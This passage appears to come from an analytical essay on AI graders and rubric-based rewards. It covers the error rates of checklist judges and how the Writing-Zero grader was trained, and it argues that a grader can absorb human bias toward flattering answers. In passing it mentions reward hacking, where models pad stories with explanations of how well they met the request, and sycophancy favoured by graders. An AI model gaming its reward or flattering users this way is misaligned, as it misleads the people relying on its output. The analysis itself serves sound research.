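where $e_{\text{item}}$ is how often the judge wrongly passes a single criterion, $e_{\text{single}}$ is how often it wrongly passes a whole answer, and $a$ measures how well it tells met criteria from unmet ones. Suppose it is right about 90% of individual criteria, so that $e_{\text{item}}$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.8, but wrongly passes 30% of bad answers when it judges them as a whole. With ten criteria, the condition holds for an answer that meets five of them and fails for one that meets six or more. Checklists may therefore be most useful early in training, when many answers are poor, and less so later, when most of the remaining failures are near misses. A developer could make essential criteria a gate and average only the others.

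Criteria for style or tact are harder to separate from approval. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Alibaba built a grader for creative writing. It reads two answers, writes principles that suit the request, criticizes both answers and scores each from 0 to 10. This looks more objective than a simple vote, and the researchers report that models trained with it were less prone to reward hacking than those trained with an ordinary reward model. They particularly wanted to stop models from padding a story with long explanations of how well it met the user's request.

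But the grader learned from human preferences too. If $S_c$ is its score for the answer that people chose and $S_r$ is its score for the one they rejected, its basic training reward was

$$R = \operatorname{sign}(S_c - S_r)$$

This is 1 if the grader agrees with the people's choice, −1 if it disagrees and 0 if it scores both answers equally.

Suppose people chose a flattering review of a poem over a candid one. The grader earns full reward for writing principles that favor the flattering review, such as "encourages the writer", and loses a point for principles that favor the candid one. Its principles would then make the bias look like a standard. The researchers also used an ordinary reward model to select the training pairs, keeping those where the preferred answer scored high and far above the other. This could have removed some careless choices, but it could also have kept the pairs that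 best matched that model's biases.

Bias toward an answer's position is easier to remove than some other biases, because order has nothing to do with quality and swapping the answers reveals the bias. Jia and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which supplied examples for training the grader, gave the first answer the higher score about 60% of the time. They kept only examples in which the model picked the preferred answer in both orders, and adjusted the later training to discourage the grader from favoring either position.

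There is no such simple swap for flattery, since changing how much an answer praises the user usually changes what it says. A developer could still write pairs of answers that meet every criterion equally well and differ only in how much they praise the user. If the grader regularly scored the more flattering answer higher, the rubric would have inherited that bias.
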